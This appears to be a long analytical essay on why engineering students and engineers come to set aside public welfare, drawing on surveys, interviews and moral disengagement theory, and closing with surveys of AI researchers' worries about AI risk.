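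At least some of these differences exist before any teaching. For the study of who leaves engineering, Bielefeldt surveyed new students at one large public university on the first or second day of class in 2014 and 2015. Students rated nine statements from 1 to 7, and Bielefeldt reported the score that marked off the top quarter of each group. In 2014, that score was 6.33 for civil engineering students, 6.31 for environmental engineering students and 6.00 for architectural engineering students. The order was the same in 2015.

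Women also start out with higher scores than men. In all four entering classes that Bielefeldt studied, the cutoff for the top quarter was 0.41 to 0.55 points higher among women. Kreth and colleagues found a similar difference near graduation. After controls, men scored 0.34 points (about a third of a standard deviation) lower than women on connectedness. Among computing majors alone, men scored 0.51 points lower. The researchers conclude that the gap is wider in computing, but with only 184 students the estimate is too imprecise to show this.

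A field can look less concerned because it has more men, who score lower on average. At Georgia Tech, men made up 70% of computing majors and 48% of all respondents. Multiplying that 22-percentage-point difference by the 0.34-point gap between men and women on connectedness gives 0.07 points, so the higher share of men explains about a sixth of computing's 0.44-point shortfall. Most of the shortfall remains unexplained, but any survey that compares a mostly male group with a mixed one will show some gap for this reason.

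### Who leaves engineering

Selection continues after students arrive, because many leave engineering. Bielefeldt counted roughly the top quarter of each entering class as having high social responsibility scores, then checked who was still in engineering or had graduated in it as of September 2016, or January 2017 for the 2015 class.

| Entered | High scorers who left | Others who left | p |
|---|---|---|---|
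| 2011 | 45% of 33 | 28% of 89 | 0.08 |
| 2012 | 44% of 16 | 34% of 41 | 0.50 |
| 2014 | 39% of 44 | 34% of 113 | 0.58 |
| 2015 | 23% of 35 | 28% of 90 | 0.66 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the last is in the opposite direction. Across the four classes, 37% of high scorers left, compared with 31% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures may understate the difference, because the two later classes had been at college for only three or four semesters and more students would have left by graduation. In the two earlier classes combined, 45% of high scorers left, compared with 30% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance.

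A smaller study that Bielefeldt describes found a much bigger gap. Researchers interviewed 34 first-year students at four institutions and identified ten who had chosen engineering largely to help disadvantaged people. Seven of the ten left engineering within three years, compared with four of the other 24. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries.

The questionnaire may have missed this because it is poor at identifying such students. The ten students' average scores on the nine statements ranged from 4.4 to 6.7, so some of the most motivated people in the study would have counted as ordinary. If the same happened in the larger survey, the comparison group included some of the students who cared most, and the true difference in leaving rates was larger than the table shows.

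The researchers interviewed nine students who had left engineering, and none had left solely because it was hard to meet their social goals through it. One gave this difficulty as a primary reason, and three more listed such concerns among their main reasons. Students also mentioned dull courses, little choice of subjects, poor results and unsupportive faculty. Across Bielefeldt's four classes, the most common destination outside engineering was environmental studies, where students choose 89% of their coursework, compared with 25% to 46% in the four engineering degrees.

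Departures like these can shift a class's average. In the 2011 class, 15 of the 33 high scorers left, along with 25 of the other 89 students, so the share of high scorers fell from 27% (33 of 122) to 22% (18 of 82).

Suppose a researcher surveyed first-years and seniors in the same spring, and the two classes had been identical at entry. High scorers would make up 27% of the first-years and 22% of the seniors, even though no student had changed their mind. The researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that engineering courses reduce students' concern. If scores follow a bell curve, the seniors' average would be about 0.09 standard deviations lower, roughly a third of the drop in Cech's panel.

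Departures cannot explain a drop within the same people, however, such as the one Cech found among students who all stayed in engineering.

Selection and training may still work together. Sax found that students become more committed to social goals when their classmates are. When the students who care most transfer to environmental studies, those who remain lose some of that influence, and their concern might weaken. A panel survey would show this as a real change in individuals, even if no professor had discouraged them.

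### Engineers at work

Most of what is known about practicing engineers comes from surveys by Erin Cech and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli. The larger one is Cech and Finelli's *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), which used a representative sample of US engineers to ask where they had received training in their responsibilities to the public and whether it made a difference. The sample had over 500 people, according to Goldenkoff and Cech, in *Are tomorrow’s engineers ready to face AI’s ethical challenges?*

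Nearly a third of the engineers said they had never received any such training, in college or since. Only about a third had received it in their undergraduate engineering programs, Cech said in *Educating People-First Engineers*, from the University of Michigan College of Engineering. The remaining third must have received it only elsewhere, such as in other parts of college, at work or through a professional society.

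Engineers who recalled training from engineering classes were more likely than the rest to understand their duty to protect public health and safety, to see a need to solve problems collectively, and to regard ethical responsibilities and social consequences as important in their own jobs. They were also 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one. Training from other parts of college, workplaces or professional societies was associated with comparatively little difference.

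Those percentages are relative, so the absolute differences are smaller. Over a quarter of the engineers reported a concerning ethical situation at work. If this measures the same thing as noticing an issue, and a third of the sample had classroom training, then about 31% of the trained engineers had noticed an issue, compared with about 24% of the others. Trained engineers may also have been more likely to act largely because they were more likely to notice an issue. If both percentages refer to all engineers, trained engineers who noticed an issue were only about 17% more likely to act on it than others who noticed one.

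Selection also happens at work. In the same survey, 17% of engineers had considered leaving their job over an ethical concern. In an earlier survey by Bielefeldt and Canney, 7% said an ethical dilemma was their main reason for leaving a previous job. A sample of practicing engineers excludes anyone who quit the profession over such concerns, and those people may have cared more than most.

### Falsified data about a phone camera

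In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), Cech and Finelli gave 120 engineers an imaginary problem at a phone company to see how they reasoned about a specific case. They recruited the engineers through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. All the engineers had at least a bachelor's degree, and on average they had earned their highest degree nine years earlier.

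The researchers asked each engineer to imagine working on a camera that unlocks a phone by recognizing its owner's face, and finding out that the boss was falsifying data to make the division look better, which nobody else knew. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four versions, in which the false data concerned toxic materials, how well the camera worked on dark skin, compliance with disability law, or the number of sexual harassment reports.

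The engineers then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each statement's average rating and the estimated difference in ratings between engineers who recalled each kind of undergraduate training and those who did not, with standard errors in parentheses. The regressions controlled for sex, race, birth outside the United States, degree level, years since the degree and the version of the story.

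| Statement | Average | Training in ethical responsibilities (32% recalled it) | Training in public welfare (19%) | Training in consequences of design (29%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is irrelevant to my work | 2.89 | −1.00 (0.25) | −0.86 (0.32) | −0.76 (0.27) |
| This happens all the time | 3.34 | −0.42 (0.24) | −0.53 (0.29) | −0.55 (0.24) |
| Reporting is outside my comfort zone | 3.54 | −0.14 (0.21) | −0.47 (0.25) | −0.37 (0.21) |
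| Colleagues might respect me less | 3.22 | −0.03 (0.22) | −0.50 (0.26) | −0.14 (0.23) |

The first statement comes closest to disengagement and shows by far the strongest association. People who recalled training in ethical responsibilities rated the issue a full point lower for irrelevance. The last two statements have more to do with fear of the consequences, and none of their six differences is significant at the 5% level. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that engineers with public welfare training felt less uncomfortable about reporting. The table contains twelve tests, so the weaker results should be treated with some caution. A standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, and only the one-point difference meets that threshold.

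That difference is also surprisingly large, given that the training behind it might have been a single lecture a decade earlier. It is about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly three times the four-year decline in Cech's panel.

Careless answering is one possible explanation. All four statements are worded so that agreement suggests disengagement, and all twelve estimates are negative. A respondent in a hurry might leave the questions about training mostly blank and then agree with whatever came next, which would produce this pattern. The team used attention checks and removed responses that looked automated, but such checks rarely catch every careless respondent.

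The comparison between the four versions is more trustworthy than the one between trained and untrained engineers because participants were randomly assigned to a version. Compared with people who read about toxic materials, those who read about disability law rated reporting 0.64 points further outside their comfort zone, and those who read about harassment 0.97 points further. Both groups also expected to lose more of their colleagues' respect. Responses to the version about dark skin did not differ significantly from responses to the one about toxic materials, but with roughly 30 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Engineers seem more willing to speak up about a chemical hazard than about access for disabled people, even when the wrongdoing is otherwise the same.

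Every version, however, involves a boss who lies, which is a microethical problem with an obvious answer. An engineer could answer correctly without considering whether the phone should recognize faces at all.

### What people remember about their training

Both surveys depend on engineers' memories of college. People who already care about ethics are more likely to report having been taught it, a bias that also affects the ratings Cech's students gave their programs. The years since college probably make this bias worse. Later experiences can also revive memories, as when an engineer who discovers a safety problem at work thinks back to what a professor said about reporting one.

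An invented example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose 200 engineers took the same ethics class, and it had no effect on any of them. Half of them care about public welfare, and 50 of those 100 remember the class, compared with only 20 of the 100 who don't care. A survey would then find that 71% of the 70 engineers who report training care about public welfare, compared with 38% of the 130 who report none. The class would appear to have nearly doubled the share of engineers who care.

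The low rates of reported training suggest that people forget what they were taught. Only 19% of the engineers in the camera survey recalled learning about responsibilities to public welfare, although accredited engineering degrees have to cover the subject. ABET's criteria already included the impact of engineering on society when many of these engineers were students. Some may have attended unaccredited programs, but others probably were taught the material and either forgot it or would not have called it training.

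Students also choose some of their courses. A student who already cares about public welfare is more likely to take an elective on technology and society, and would probably have become a more attentive engineer than other students even without it.

Faulty memory might even explain why classes appear to work better than training on the job. Workplace training is usually more recent, and employers often require it of everyone, so people may report it whether or not they care about public welfare. They took college classes longer ago, so their interest in the subject has more influence on whether they remember them. Recall bias would therefore inflate the apparent benefit of classes more, and classes could look better even if the two were equally effective. Cech offers a different explanation, which is plausible. She argues that students learn that public welfare matters to their work when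 professors discuss it in a course that counts toward the major, whereas companies have reason not to train engineers to question what the company does.

For this reason, the surveys don't justify giving up on training by employers. Cech and Finelli (2025) cite the 2024 results in *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* when they write that graduates are unlikely to receive effective training at work. The results fit that view, but they would look much the same if most workplace training were poor and a good program could still succeed. Researchers could remove the memory problem by using college transcripts to identify the courses engineers took. They could deal with self-selection by comparing people who graduated just before and just after a college made such a course compulsory.

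## How engineers come to set social consequences aside

Surveys can show that concern has fallen without explaining why. Sociologists have looked for the cause in beliefs that students pick up while learning engineering. Psychologists have studied the excuses that people in any line of work make to themselves. Interviews suggest that many students may also still care but stop believing they can change anything.

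There is some reason to look for a cause inside engineering programs. Schiff and colleagues compared Georgia Tech students who had entered with the same social responsibility scores, and found that engineering majors finished 0.17 to 0.19 points below students in other subjects, or about a third of a standard deviation. Only about 50 of the 124 students were outside engineering, and the engineers may already have been losing interest at eighteen. Still, like Sax's results, the gap is evidence against aging as the explanation. Cech raised that possibility in 2013, telling IEEE Spectrum in remarks excerpted by UMBC that young adults might simply be growing more cynical.

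### Three beliefs that students may learn

Cech's own explanation is that engineering has a culture, and that newcomers absorb it along with thermodynamics and circuits. Interviewed for NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), she stressed that this is not "a case of cold-hearted people." She blames three beliefs:

- Depoliticization is the belief that engineers can and should keep social and political questions out of their work.
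- Technical/social dualism is the division of engineering into technical and social tasks, with the social ones valued less.
- Meritocratic ideology is the belief that people succeed through talent and effort and fail for lack of them, so the resulting inequalities are fair.

An invented problem set shows how the three differ. It asks students to design a prepaid water meter for an apartment building:

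1. Choose a valve that closes within two seconds at normal water pressure and costs less than $40.
2. Write the logic that shuts off the water when a household's credit runs out.
3. Estimate how long the battery will last.

A student designing a prepaid water meter can drop every question about people and still get full marks. She might ask whether the meter should ever cut off a home completely, or should leave a trickle for drinking. If she believes in depoliticization, she will leave that decision to the city council and out of her engineering class. She might also wonder whether elderly tenants will understand the low-credit warning. She would have to talk to tenants to find out, and if she accepts technical/social dualism, she will regard that as a job for customer service. Finally, she may notice that the meter will mostly cut off poor households. If she holds the meritocratic view,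 she will think those households should have budgeted better and see no unfairness in the design to correct.

The evidence for depoliticization comes mostly from students' own accounts. In *The (Mis)Framing of Social Justice*, Cech (2013) quotes a student at a public university in the western United States who wished her courses covered the consequences of technology: "Really, we're just doing the technical stuff." The Georgia Tech survey is consistent with her account. At least once a month, 68% of the students explored questions of social responsibility on their own, for example through online videos, and 59% discussed them with friends. Only 20% encountered these questions that often in courses for their major, and 22% in internships.

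A crowded timetable explains some of these accounts. Cech quotes another student, at Smith, who had loved political debate in high school but could no longer follow it because she had not been able to take a single class in government or public policy. Such a timetable would have this effect even if every professor thought that politics belonged in engineering.

Cech argues that students can keep depoliticization going without believing in it. Those who care about justice may stay quiet in class because they expect others to ignore or criticize them, so a whole class could be silent even if most students privately wanted to talk. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because silence is consistent with it whatever students believe. Confidential surveys help, because students who were only going along would have little reason to lower their ratings when classmates would never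 see them. Ratings fell in Cech's panel, so some students had probably changed their minds.

The 2014 results also allow an indirect test of whether keeping politics out of class is the main cause of the decline, because Cech asked first-year students how much their programs emphasized the policy implications of engineering. Students who gave a rating one point higher later scored 0.15 to 0.20 points higher on the four measures of concern, and only two of the four results were significant. The figures for an emphasis on ethical and social issues were 0.26 to 0.35. If keeping politics out were the main cause, we would expect an emphasis on policy to protect students' concern at least as well, but it seems to do less. Like Cech's other measures of emphasis, though, these ratings reflect only what each student noticed. A better test would be to ask students every year whether politics belongs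 in engineering, and check whether concern then falls among those who come to say no. Cech's regressions include no such question about any of the three beliefs.

### What engineers do all day

The idea of a technical/social dualism comes from people who watched engineers work. *Dualisms, Hierarchies and Gender in Engineering* (2000), which draws partly on a pilot study of software developers, describes engineers' habit of treating the technical and the social as mutually exclusive, with the technical as central to being an engineer. Wendy Faulkner, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, developed this idea in a study of men and women in engineering. She interviewed engineers and shadowed some of them at work, according to the data record, *Genders in/of engineering interviews, 2004-2005* (Faulkner, 2020).

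The best-known result comes from Faulkner's *'Nuts and Bolts and People'* (2007), which found that building design depends heavily on dealing with people. New engineers soon discover this after a degree spent on calculations. Some come to find it the most rewarding part of the job, while others cling to a narrow "nuts and bolts" identity, and nearly all move between the two. Faulkner concludes that the narrow identity survives partly because it fits familiar ideas of masculinity. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the project adds that people repeatedly talked in line with the stereotypes but departed from them in practice. It also reports no evidence for the common claim that women engineers have better people skills than men.

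This is good evidence that engineers describe themselves in dualistic terms, but weaker evidence that the dualism leads them to ignore the public. If engineers spend much of the day on social tasks, the belief is not keeping them from those tasks. "Social" here also mostly means working with clients, contractors and colleagues, which an engineer can do well without ever thinking about the people who live next to the building.

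Cech's panel shows a hint of the same gap. Students who saw more emphasis on writing, a typical "social" skill, later gave more importance to understanding the consequences of technology, by 0.35 points for each point of emphasis. The corresponding difference in social consciousness was only 0.07 points. Niles, Roudbari and Contreras (2020), in *Integrating Social Justice and Political Engagement into Engineering*, argue that presenting engineering as both social and technical addresses the dualism but does not necessarily lead to engagement with public welfare. Students working on a revised problem set could interview tenants about the meter's display without being asked to consider whether to cut off the tenants' water.

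### Blaming people for their own bad luck

Cech illustrates meritocratic ideology with a story from her time as an engineering student. When she gave a talk in her ethics course on why affirmative action policies exist, a classmate scoffed that poor people are poor because they are "lazy and stupid," and most of the class laughed and nodded. She also quotes an MIT engineering student who opposed a policy of equal numbers of women and men at work because "a woman will succeed if she wants to succeed." Cech and others found that women studying engineering interpreted even examples of sexism in meritocratic terms.

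The evidence doesn't show that engineering programs teach the belief. Cech acknowledges that most Americans explain inequality in these terms, so many students probably arrive with the belief. She also notes that people who hold it may be more likely to choose engineering. Other kinds of training may promote it more strongly. In one study she cites, senior women at science and engineering firms were more likely to explain gender inequality by merit if they had gone to business school.

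The belief could cause concern to decline during the degree only if it grew stronger over that time, and by more than it did among students in other subjects. If a panel study showed the belief holding steady while engineering students' concern fell, that would be strong evidence against this part of Cech's explanation. The belief also explains disregard for fewer kinds of consequences than the other two do, since it gives engineers a reason to ignore who can afford a product but not to ignore a gas leak.

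### Eight ways to excuse harm

Cech describes engineers who do not see a social question as theirs, whereas Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is about people who could see that they are doing harm but avoid feeling bad about it. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues explain in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (1996) that people normally keep themselves in check by disapproving of their own conduct. They can selectively switch off this disapproval by linking a harmful act to a worthy purpose, obscuring their own part in it, disregarding the injury or vilifying the victims.

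The theory includes eight mechanisms. The examples below involve hypothetical engineers at the company that makes the water meter, after the meter has cut off water to several families with small children.

| Mechanism | How it works | What an engineer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a good cause. | "Prepayment keeps the utility solvent, so everyone has water." |
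| Euphemistic labeling | A mild name hides the harm. | "It was only a service pause." |
| Advantageous comparison | Something else is worse. | "The old system took people to court." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Someone in authority is responsible. | "The utility wrote the specification." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people took part that nobody is to blame. | "Forty of us worked on it, and I only did the valve." |
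| Disregarding or distorting consequences | The harm is small, or nobody looks for it. | "Nobody ever suffered from a few dry hours." |
| Dehumanization | The victims are less than fully human. | "Those people live like animals anyway." |
| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves. | "They could see their credit running out." |

Attribution of blame is close to meritocratic ideology, and an engineer who displaces responsibility may sound just like one who believes in depoliticization. *Moral Disengagement*, a textbook chapter by Wilburn and Imler, also lists gradual moral disengagement, in which people get used to harm in small steps. This resembles the normalization of deviance that researchers have described in organizations before major accidents.

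Engineering students do use these excuses. Zoltowski, Jesiek and colleagues, in *Foundations of Social and Ethical Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (2020), report that seven of the eight mechanisms appeared in interviews with first-year students in the panel that Howland's team later analyzed. However, the students' scores for moral disengagement were similar to or lower than those in other studies. The researchers also proposed a new mechanism, "unreflective disengagement." The name suggests that it covers people who need no excuse because they have not thought about the question, which would make it similar to what Cech describes.

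The theory implies that excuses affect what engineers do, so removing one should make a difference. Suppose the meter company gave one named engineer the authority to change the shutoff rule. If she had been relying on displacement, she could no longer say that the utility decides, and she ought to feel some pressure to reconsider. If she carried on as before, she was probably indifferent all along, and the excuse had not influenced her.

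### What a stable total can hide

Over four years, the panel's average total score for moral disengagement hardly changed. But when Kim, Jesiek and Howland (2021) examined the eight mechanisms separately, they found changes in three. According to Howland and colleagues' summary of the results, displacement of responsibility rose, while diffusion of responsibility and attribution of blame fell.

This may not show up in the total, which is the sum of all the ratings. On the questionnaire, students rate three statements for each mechanism from 1 to 5, so each mechanism contributes between 3 and 15 points. If displacement rose by one point and the other two each fell by half a point, the total would not change.

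Adding up the scores also implies that someone who uses many excuses is more disengaged than someone who relies on one, but one excuse is usually enough to disengage. An engineer who would build anything her manager asked for might strongly agree with every statement about displacement and strongly disagree with all the others. She would score 15 + (7 × 3) = 36, while the average first-year student scored 48.7, so the scale would rank this engineer as unusually scrupulous.

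Part of the rise in displacement may reflect students' sympathy for people in hard circumstances, and not only a readiness to leave responsibility to the boss as they approached junior jobs. The *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale*, a related version of the questionnaire from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, includes under displacement the statement that people living in bad conditions cannot be blamed for behaving aggressively. A student who has learned about poverty since high school might agree with this more than she used to, and might also become less inclined to blame victims. Attribution of blame did fall, and the same students came to attach more importance to racial understanding. If sympathy does explain part of the rise, these students were moving away from meritocratic ideology during their degrees.

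The fall in diffusion of responsibility is easier to take at face value. One of CUHK's statements is that nobody can blame a person who plays only a small part in the harm a group causes. Four years of team projects could well make students less willing to accept this. Someone who builds a single module of an AI system could easily make the same excuse, so the fall is mildly encouraging.

*We're Just Geeks* (Blasco, 2021) found that business students also used their specialties as grounds for displacing responsibility. If business and engineering students both say that such questions are outside their expertise, the cause may lie more in specialization, which is common to most professions, than in engineering culture.

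### Students who care and give up

If professors' neglect were the whole problem, it should disappear in programs that take public welfare seriously. Niles and several co-authors studied two such programs for *Resisting and assisting engagement with public welfare in engineering education* (2020). They interviewed 26 students and made 60 observations of classes, presentations, events and social groups. Even there, students had difficulty in four areas:

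- defining and defending their identities as engineers;
- justifying nontechnical work as valuable and relevant to engineering;
- rethinking what counts as expertise, so that a community's knowledge could shape their projects;
- dealing with ambiguous questions and ethics.

Students' trouble over identity and nontechnical work fits the idea that technical/social dualism survives even where the faculty reject it. A student who spent a week interviewing tenants would have to explain why that counted as engineering, while nobody has to defend a stress calculation. Dualism isn't needed to explain the difficulty with ambiguous questions, which are hard for anyone whose other homework has right answers. The study also had no comparison group from ordinary programs, where students might report fewer difficulties simply because they never try to combine technical and nontechnical work.

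Schiff and colleagues interviewed 19 Georgia Tech students, 14 of them engineering majors, in their second year and again in their fourth. The researchers judged that 13 of the 19 had developed a greater sense of social responsibility, but for ten of them the change was minor and mostly a matter of awareness. Several students, for instance, had learned about racial injustice during the protests of 2020. Students' confidence that they could bring about positive change tended to decline as graduation approached, and in some cases the researchers traced this to summer internships.

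One music technology student, particularly committed to social responsibility, said she constantly had to "make business cases for ethics", which meant extra work on every project. A computer science student had become more cynical about the tech industry and her own potential to influence it. She felt as if she had two identities whose morals did not always match, and she expected to pursue her social goals through side projects and volunteering.

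The computer science student still cares. But if she pursues her social goals only on weekends, her employer will get the same work from her as from a colleague who never had any. An engineer who loses confidence can therefore become as disengaged at work as one who stops caring.

Losing concern and losing what psychologists call self-efficacy need different remedies. An engineer who has lost concern no longer thinks the people affected are important. One who has lost self-efficacy still thinks they are but expects that nothing she does will help, so a safe channel for objections might lead her to engage again.

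Existing scores mix the two. Professional connectedness, the measure that fell at Georgia Tech, has two components, one of which covers the costs and benefits of social responsibility. The score could fall because students came to think that helping people requires more sacrifice, even if they wanted to help as much as before. Their scores for personal social awareness stayed steady, which fits this explanation. It fits Cech's results less well, because people can think it important to understand the consequences of technology even if they have no power over them. But students who expect to have no influence may see little point in learning what the consequences are.

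Internships do not always discourage social concern. In the Georgia Tech survey, students who had dealt with social responsibility more often in their internships finished college with higher professional connectedness than students with the same starting scores who had dealt with it less. Perhaps students are discouraged by workplaces where nobody raises the subject, or where raising it changes nothing. College may have a similar effect. Zoltowski and colleagues report that students in their panel came to see their universities as having a weaker ethical climate, and suggest that the culture of engineering departments may be partly responsible.

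Growing realism can also be good. Claussen, Howland and colleagues (2021) studied interviews with one student from the same project, whom they call Corvin. Over his degree he moved from idealism to pragmatism and adjusted his view of how engineers should balance their responsibilities to the public and to their employers. Such a student may have become resigned, or he may have learned which problems he can do something about. Researchers would have to see what he does in his first job to tell which.

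### The case for leaving social ends to others

Some engineers would deny that setting social questions aside is a failing at all. Samuel Florman, a civil engineer known for his essays on the profession, argued that engineers owe the public competent and honest work, but that society as a whole should decide what the work is for. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An engineer's training shows how to build things and predict how they will behave. It gives no special authority about which social ends are worth pursuing.
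2. Engineers disagree about those ends as much as other citizens do, so asking them all to follow their consciences would not produce any agreed public good.
3. Decisions that bind everyone should rest with people who answer to the public, such as elected legislators and the regulators they oversee.
4. Engineers should therefore work competently within the law and pursue their views about social ends as citizens, not through their designs.

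An engineer who accepts this argument is not disengaged, because she has reasons for her view and can say who ought to decide. Schiff and colleagues mention a related "minimalist" view that engineers must avoid causing harm directly but need not promote the social good. One of their interviewees, an aerospace engineering student, came close to this view when he said doing good was a lower priority for him than making sure he was not "doing bad."

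History gives some support to Florman's argument. Cech recounts that in the 1920s some people called for engineers and scientists to help bring technical decision-making into government, hoping to reduce emotion, corruption and politics. Anyone who is alarmed by that idea already accepts much of Florman's third step.

Cech's main objection is that engineers cannot leave social choices to others, because putting speed, size and cost ahead of quality or sustainability is already a social choice. In the case of the water meter, a legislature is unlikely to specify how many minutes of warning a tenant gets before the valve closes, so someone on the design team will pick a number. This is a serious problem for the fourth step, but it doesn't defeat the whole argument, because the fact that engineers constantly make small social choices doesn't show that they should make the large ones, such as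 whether a city should have prepaid water at all.

Another reply is that elected bodies should decide, but they have to know that there is something to decide. Engineers often see a hazard first, because they run the tests and read the failure reports. The duty in the codes to report dangers to the authorities makes them watchdogs for the public. *Training Watchdog Engineers* (2021), in the American Society for Engineering Education's magazine *ASEE Prism*, breaks this role into three steps: engineers have to recognize the responsibility, know how to intervene and be willing to act. None of these steps lets engineers make the final decision. Florman's third step depends on the information engineers give the people in charge, because a city council can't control a risk if the only people who understand it have decided that it isn't their concern.

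Engineers are not always the first to notice a problem, though. In the NSPE interview, Cech described a lab developing software to help autistic children learn to read facial expressions. When a group from a lower-income high school toured the lab, several visitors couldn't get the software to work, and one said that it didn't work on black people. The student was right. Everyone in the lab was white, and nobody had thought to try the software on a person with darker skin. The researchers' expertise didn't help them see the problem, because they hadn't looked for it. If engineers are to give the public early warning, they also have a duty to look for problems, which includes asking people unlike themselves. Technical/social dualism leads engineers to undervalue this kind of work.

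Cech's panel offers a rough check on whether an argument like Florman's had persuaded students. Their rating for improving society fell least of all, while their ratings for understanding the consequences of technology and how people use machines fell most. The comparison is imperfect, because the first question was about personal values and the other two were about a successful career. Still, students who accepted the argument would probably have shown the opposite pattern. They might well have cared less about improving society through engineering, but they would have had every reason to go on valuing knowledge of what technology does to people, since they would need to explain it to whoever was deciding.

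## What surveys of AI researchers show

Most AI researchers expect their technology to do more good than harm, but nearly all report some worry about it. Most also agree that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for their effects. These findings don't settle whether AI researchers are disengaged, because survey questions are mostly about what researchers believe about AI, and seldom about what they see as their own job or what they have done about their worries.

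### What 4,260 researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), from University College London, reports the largest recent survey. It analyzes answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. The team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors in June and July 2024. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis uses answers from only 4.3% of those invited. More than three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

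Of the AI researchers surveyed, 9% thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 87% thought that the benefits are greater or that the two balance. In a 2023 survey of the UK public, the figures were 28% and 57%.

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them, though another 542 people left the question blank.

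Researchers can therefore view the overall balance favorably and still worry a good deal. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 0.2% counted as indifferent, compared with 3.1% of the public.

What researchers worry about matters more here than how much they worry. Nearly a quarter of the written answers in the UCL survey mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a system leaves the lab. The team sees some evidence of a "division of moral labour," in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how people use it. This would be close to what Cech calls depoliticization. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people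 who worried about misuse described a specific case.

But naming misuse as a worry is weak evidence that a researcher thinks preventing it is someone else's responsibility. A researcher who fears that criminals will use her model may spend her days making it harder to abuse. The team asked researchers what worried them but didn't ask who should address it.

### More hopeful than the public

The Pew Research Center offers the most direct comparison between experts and the American public because it asked both groups the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,013 U.S. residents who had spoken or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, with a response rate of 12%. Some of the conferences dealt with business, government or ethics, so the experts include people who have never trained a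 model.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller, more recent survey. It compared 76 academics and industry practitioners with 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, in 2025. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and encouraged people to pass the survey on, so the response rate can't be calculated.

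| Survey and year of answers | Negative view | Researchers or experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% (UK, 2023) |
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | Negative effect on the United States over 20 years | 15% | 34% |
| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | Negative effect on society now | 46% | 83% |
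| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | Negative effect on society in future | 51% | 77% |

People who work on AI were less negative than the public in every comparison, but the share with negative views ranged from 9% to 51%. The small size of the 2025 sample can't explain that range, since the margin of error on its 46% figure is about 11 percentage points either way.

The survey questions differ too much to show whether researchers turned against AI between 2024 and 2025. Someone may think that AI has been bad for society so far and still believe that its potential benefits outweigh its risks. The samples differ as well. When Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be free to train models on public data without explicit consent, 31% of practitioners said yes, close to the one in four who supported unrestricted training on public material in the UCL survey. But only 4% of their public respondents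 agreed, compared with 20% of the UK public on the UCL version of the question (Tech Brew, 2025). Different wording may account for part of that gap, but Loakman and Lin's public sample, recruited partly through Reddit, may also have been unusually hostile to AI.

On specific harms, the experts in the Pew survey were often as worried as the public. Seventy percent of the experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were as concerned about biased decisions. The two groups disagreed most about jobs. Job losses highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts. Disengagement could explain this difference, since the experts may have felt their own jobs were safer than a cashier's. A disagreement about economics could also explain it, because only 39% of the experts expected AI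 to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public.

### How many fear a catastrophe

Researchers' views on the worst outcomes seem to depend on how they are asked. In the UCL survey, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk (the danger that AI could cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe) as their greatest worry. The UCL team presents this result as a corrective to public debate about AI safety.

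An earlier survey gives a very different impression. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the future of AI, including how likely it was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Roughly 40% of respondents in this series of surveys put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

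The two results are compatible. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still write "misinformation" when asked for one worry, because misinformation is already here. The UCL categories also split related fears into "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk brings the total to at most 12%, so catastrophe was still the main worry of only a minority.

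Both questions skew the answers. Asking for a probability of extinction raises the idea with people who may never have thought about it, and some will write down 5% or 10% because zero feels overconfident. Asking for one worry leaves out any others a respondent has. The Pew survey took a middle course by asking how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. Of the experts, 20% thought this extremely or very likely, and another 30% thought it somewhat likely, though "major harm" can mean much less than extinction.

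All these answers also date from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems were far less capable than now. Finding out what researchers currently think about catastrophe requires newer data.

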